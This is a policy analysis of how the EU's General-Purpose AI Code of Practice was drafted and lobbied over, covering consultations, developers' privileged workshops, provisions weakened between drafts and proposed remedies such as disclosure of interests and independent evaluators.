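Insurers pay for crashes, and most of those that gave a view in the British vehicle consultations wanted a strict standard. Advanced AI has no comparable insurance industry yet. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) expects that a clear legal standard of care would make the risks insurable. Insurers, which would have money, data and a reason to want fewer accidents, might then respond to AI consultations.

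For now, campaign groups and academics do most of this work, and they don't all mean the same thing by safety. Martin Coulter of Reuters reported that applicants to help draft the EU's code of practice on AI models included Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights; the Future of Life Institute, which concentrates on extreme risks; and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Government safety institutes mostly take part in other ways. The EU invited public bodies that assess AI risks to observe the drafting, and the drafters committed to taking the institutes' standards into account.

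Officials also have to ask about severe harm if they want consultations to produce answers about it. California and Colorado consulted on automated decisions in areas such as jobs and loans. The White House asked for ideas on an AI plan whose stated purpose was to remove barriers. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so it did not prompt respondents to discuss the systems that now worry safety researchers most.

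### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The final AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable or widely used models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

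The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of the Act, consulted for seven weeks from 30 July 2024. *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), by the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, reproduces the form with the group's answers. The form was available only in English, and its free-text boxes held 700 characters, roughly 100 words, although respondents could also attach a document. Questions about documentation and copyright came first, followed by a section on which systemic risks to list, how to assess and reduce them, and how companies should govern themselves.

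According to CEPIC (2024), which represents picture agencies, 427 respondents took part. Industry made up 32% of them, rights holders 25%, civil society 16% and academia 13%. Industry's share was lower than its 44% to 48% share of organisations in other AI consultations, but some rights holders, such as publishers and picture agencies, are also businesses. Counting all rights holders as business would raise the share to 57%, although most rights holders wanted stricter copyright rules than the AI developers did.

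The Office then asked thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, led the group on technical safeguards. The chairs could not have a financial interest in the outcome. Safety researchers therefore had more influence as drafters than their numbers among the respondents would suggest.

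Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The AI Office kept their answers confidential, so outsiders cannot compare what each group asked for with what it got, a comparison they can make in California.

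### The developers' workshops

Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, as well as places in the general meetings. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they were the code's "main addressees". That is a fair reason to hear them separately, since only they would have to follow it.

The case against the arrangement comes mainly from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl. It relies on leaked lobbying papers and interviews, some of them anonymous. The investigators asked the Commission for comment but received no reply before publication.

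According to their account, fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the developers invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they had to send questions in advance through an app and vote for the best. The AI Office would normally take the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. The Commission says people could give verbal feedback. Both accounts could be true if only those with a speaking slot could talk, but the deadline for requesting a slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the document.

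The AI Office held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, said officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but the investigators' sources said it did not share them.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations, but that count is a poor measure of access, because developers had a conversation while the other participants submitted questions through an app.

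The AI Office also hired three outside bodies to help run the process, all with ties to the developers. One was CEPS, the think tank that analysed the replies on the AI Act's definition and bans. Its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not necessarily a conflict of interest but could be problematic. Sources said the contractors mostly organised meetings, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

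Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but thought that its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. Money and staff would help people overcome both barriers, which equal access to meetings would not remove.

### What changed between drafts

Several provisions became weaker between December 2024 and March 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's comparison.

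| Provision | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | On a list of risks for potential consideration |
| Training data from other organisations | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
| Copyright infringement | Ban on infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

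Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, in identical words. The second draft included the duty, the companies objected, and the third draft removed it, which suggests that they influenced the change.

Another explanation is the Act's definition of systemic risk, which depends on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A weak model can discriminate too, so a drafter could conclude that discrimination falls outside the definition. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the American digital rights group CDT, calls this reading too narrow and notes that the Act's preamble mentions bias and threats to privacy. The drafters may have found the legal argument convincing, or they may have adopted it because it was convenient once the companies had made it.

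Civil society participants also objected, pointing out in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that an international scientific report on AI safety lists bias, scams and child sexual abuse material among the established harms of general-purpose AI. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act told the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that they blamed American companies and the Trump administration.

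When discrimination came off the compulsory list, groups that work on fundamental rights lost a great deal, but groups that worry mainly about catastrophe lost little. Nuclear risks and loss of human control were already on the list in the second draft. A company can therefore accept tests for extreme dangers while resisting duties on harms that its products already cause. An official who hears only that "safety groups" accept a rule would miss the difference between these groups.

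Some changes helped smaller companies. ACT (2024), a trade body for app developers, asked for standard templates in its comments on the first draft, and the third draft included a documentation form. The survey on the first draft invited participants to suggest a performance indicator for each measure. By the third draft, the chairs had dropped all indicators and said they had strengthened the reporting duties instead. Without indicators, officials will find it harder to tell whether a company's safety measures work.

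Some of the code's requirements survived or became stricter in the final version. According to *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm Freshfields, the final copyright chapter "significantly raises the bar" compared with the third draft, published in March. The final safety chapter still requires companies to adopt a detailed framework before they release a model and to monitor the model afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Judging the lobbying by the March draft alone would overstate how much the companies won.

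### Complaints from three sides

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and said that members of civil society led the working groups. Civil society organisations felt that the companies had drowned them out. Both sides had a point, since academics wrote the drafts but developers had better access to meetings.

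Rights holders were unhappy with the process and the result. The European Writers' Council told the Commission that the procedure was rushed and "highly inappropriate". The council never received the full list of participants it had requested, so its secretary general wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up to find allies. Its main demand was a title-by-title list of the works used in training, because authors cannot complain about uses they don't know about.

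After criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". But the Commission refused requests to delay the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The drafters told participants that their feedback had produced "substantial changes", but no group could learn from such a general statement why it lost.

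### Signatures as leverage

Companies can refuse to sign a voluntary code, which gives them power that respondents to an ordinary consultation lack. Meta said in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the code would be "a joke", so officials had to concede enough to win their signatures. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the American government added to the pressure by sending the Commission a letter against the code.

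In the final weeks, the developers also saw a text that others did not. IAPP reported that members of the European Parliament complained about this, and Nemitz and Oueslati say that a few leading American companies also had bilateral meetings. They think the Commission underestimated the strength of its position, because it could have approved the code without any signatures and the companies would still have had to obey the Act or leave the European market.

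The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese company signed, according to TechInformed, and neither did Meta. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

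xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the hardest part to accept. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. Copyright rules can restrict the data on which every model depends, while many of the safety practices were ones that leading developers already followed in some form. Safety rules may meet more resistance once they require a company to delay or withdraw a product.

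Lobbying has continued since the code was written. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Its discussions could settle what "reasonable efforts" means in practice, and no civil society groups are signatories.

In autumn 2026 the Commission also took comments on draft rules for the AI Office's enforcement proceedings, which concern AI systems rather than the code itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November, broadly supports the draft's provisions on access to case files and time limits for bringing cases. It asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Outside researchers or worried employees may know something that the company's own documents omit, but they are unlikely to come forward if the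 company can easily identify them.

### How companies influence AI policy

Consultation is only one of the ways companies influence AI rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States, about which channels of influence matter most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
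| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Withholding information came up in nine interviews, while information overload, the method closest to what Wagner described, came up in only one. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that firms cite fewer sources than other commenters. If the experts are right, officials should worry more about what developers leave out of their submissions than about how long the submissions are.

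A former congressional staffer said another technique companies like is to argue about technical details, where disputing their claims is like arguing with the military about its own statistics. The public then drops out of the discussion because the question has changed from how much risk to accept to how to design a test.

The study records only how outsiders see developers of general-purpose AI, because the researchers did not contact anyone who worked for one at the time. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and were more worried that lobbying would produce weak rules or none. Capture was also hard to define, because the experts named 14 different goals for regulation and a rule can serve one goal at the expense of another.

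*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is less cautious. It identifies 27 patterns of capture and finds 249 examples in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Arguments that regulation stifles innovation and complaints about red tape were among the most common. But companies can make these arguments and lose, and the arguments are sometimes correct, so the study is better evidence of how companies talk about regulation than of how often they defeat it.

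A company's own safety work can also serve its lobbying. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines privacy technologies, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave as intended, as ways to influence the law. A developer that publishes an impressive evaluation can argue that a binding rule is unnecessary. The evaluation may still be good work, so officials need someone other than the developer to check it.

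Researchers outside the companies are not always independent either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence and found that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president for AI research.

### The case for listening to developers

Developers know things that make rules better. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators expertise and information about systems they cannot otherwise see. British officials, for example, learned from respondents that no driving technology worked in the way one proposal assumed. Such input can keep regulators from requiring impossible tests, which protect nobody. Companies also have reason to prevent badly designed rules, which cost money without reducing risk.

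*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the common fear that large firms want strict rules to keep out competitors. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could try to sway a central AI regulator. Rights holders sent a quarter of the responses on the code of practice, which supports the second point. Companies using AI rules against competitors came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues.

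Some companies do ask for binding rules. Anthropic, for example, asked for them on security testing, with conditions. The experts offered several explanations for such requests, including sincere concern about safety. A company may also want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have to pay for it too. A rule requested for that selfish reason could still make everyone safer.

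Officials should compare a company's general support for regulation with its position on actual bills. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required documentation and reviews for the largest models. Large parts of the technology industry opposed it, even though it covered few models, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Similarly, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said in early 2025 that regulation was not Europe's main problem, but that July Mistral joined other companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

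### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Funded participation** addresses the most obvious shortage, which is staff. Civil society groups often had one or two people following the whole code, and an anonymous source said that the largest companies had more policy staff than all the groups together. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the field but did not test its effects. The closest evidence comes from Norway, where invitations appeared to increase the number of responses, though more responses don't necessarily mean more influence. Still, money would help groups take part in every drafting round, and most participants in the EU agencies' consultations appeared only once.

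**Citizens' panels** suit questions that expertise cannot settle, such as how much risk is acceptable. The British workshops on self-driving vehicles suggest a panel can give officials better-informed public views than a quick poll. A panel cannot determine whether a test for dangerous capabilities works, and its influence depends on whether officials act on what they hear.

**Disclosure of interests** has stronger evidence behind it and costs little. Answers to the British question about tobacco links showed how much respondents' views can vary with their interests. Hemmerich and colleagues, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest and on work that was not peer reviewed. AI regulators could ask respondents, advisers and contractors a similar question. Regulators need information from developers,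 so they should not ignore developers' responses as ministers ignored the tobacco industry's.

Requiring replies to comments lets outsiders check the reasoning behind a decision. If the chairs had published their reasons for moving discrimination to the optional list, for example, readers could have judged whether the legal argument was sound. But required replies do not give weaker groups much more influence. Love found that American agencies often cite comments without changing the rule.

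**Independent technical evaluators** are the only remedy here that directly reduces developers' control of the evidence. The support for them is indirect and comes mainly from the EU agencies' consultations, where regulated firms dominated on banking but not on food safety, which outsiders can test for themselves. Banking and food differ in many other ways that could explain part of that gap. Evaluators can also depend on developers for fees or for access to the models.

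According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the final code requires independent outside evaluations of the most advanced models, with two exemptions. One covers models that are at least as safe as another model that has already met the requirements. The other applies when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A shortage of evaluators would therefore excuse developers from outside testing, so governments may achieve more by paying to train evaluators than by rewriting the clause.
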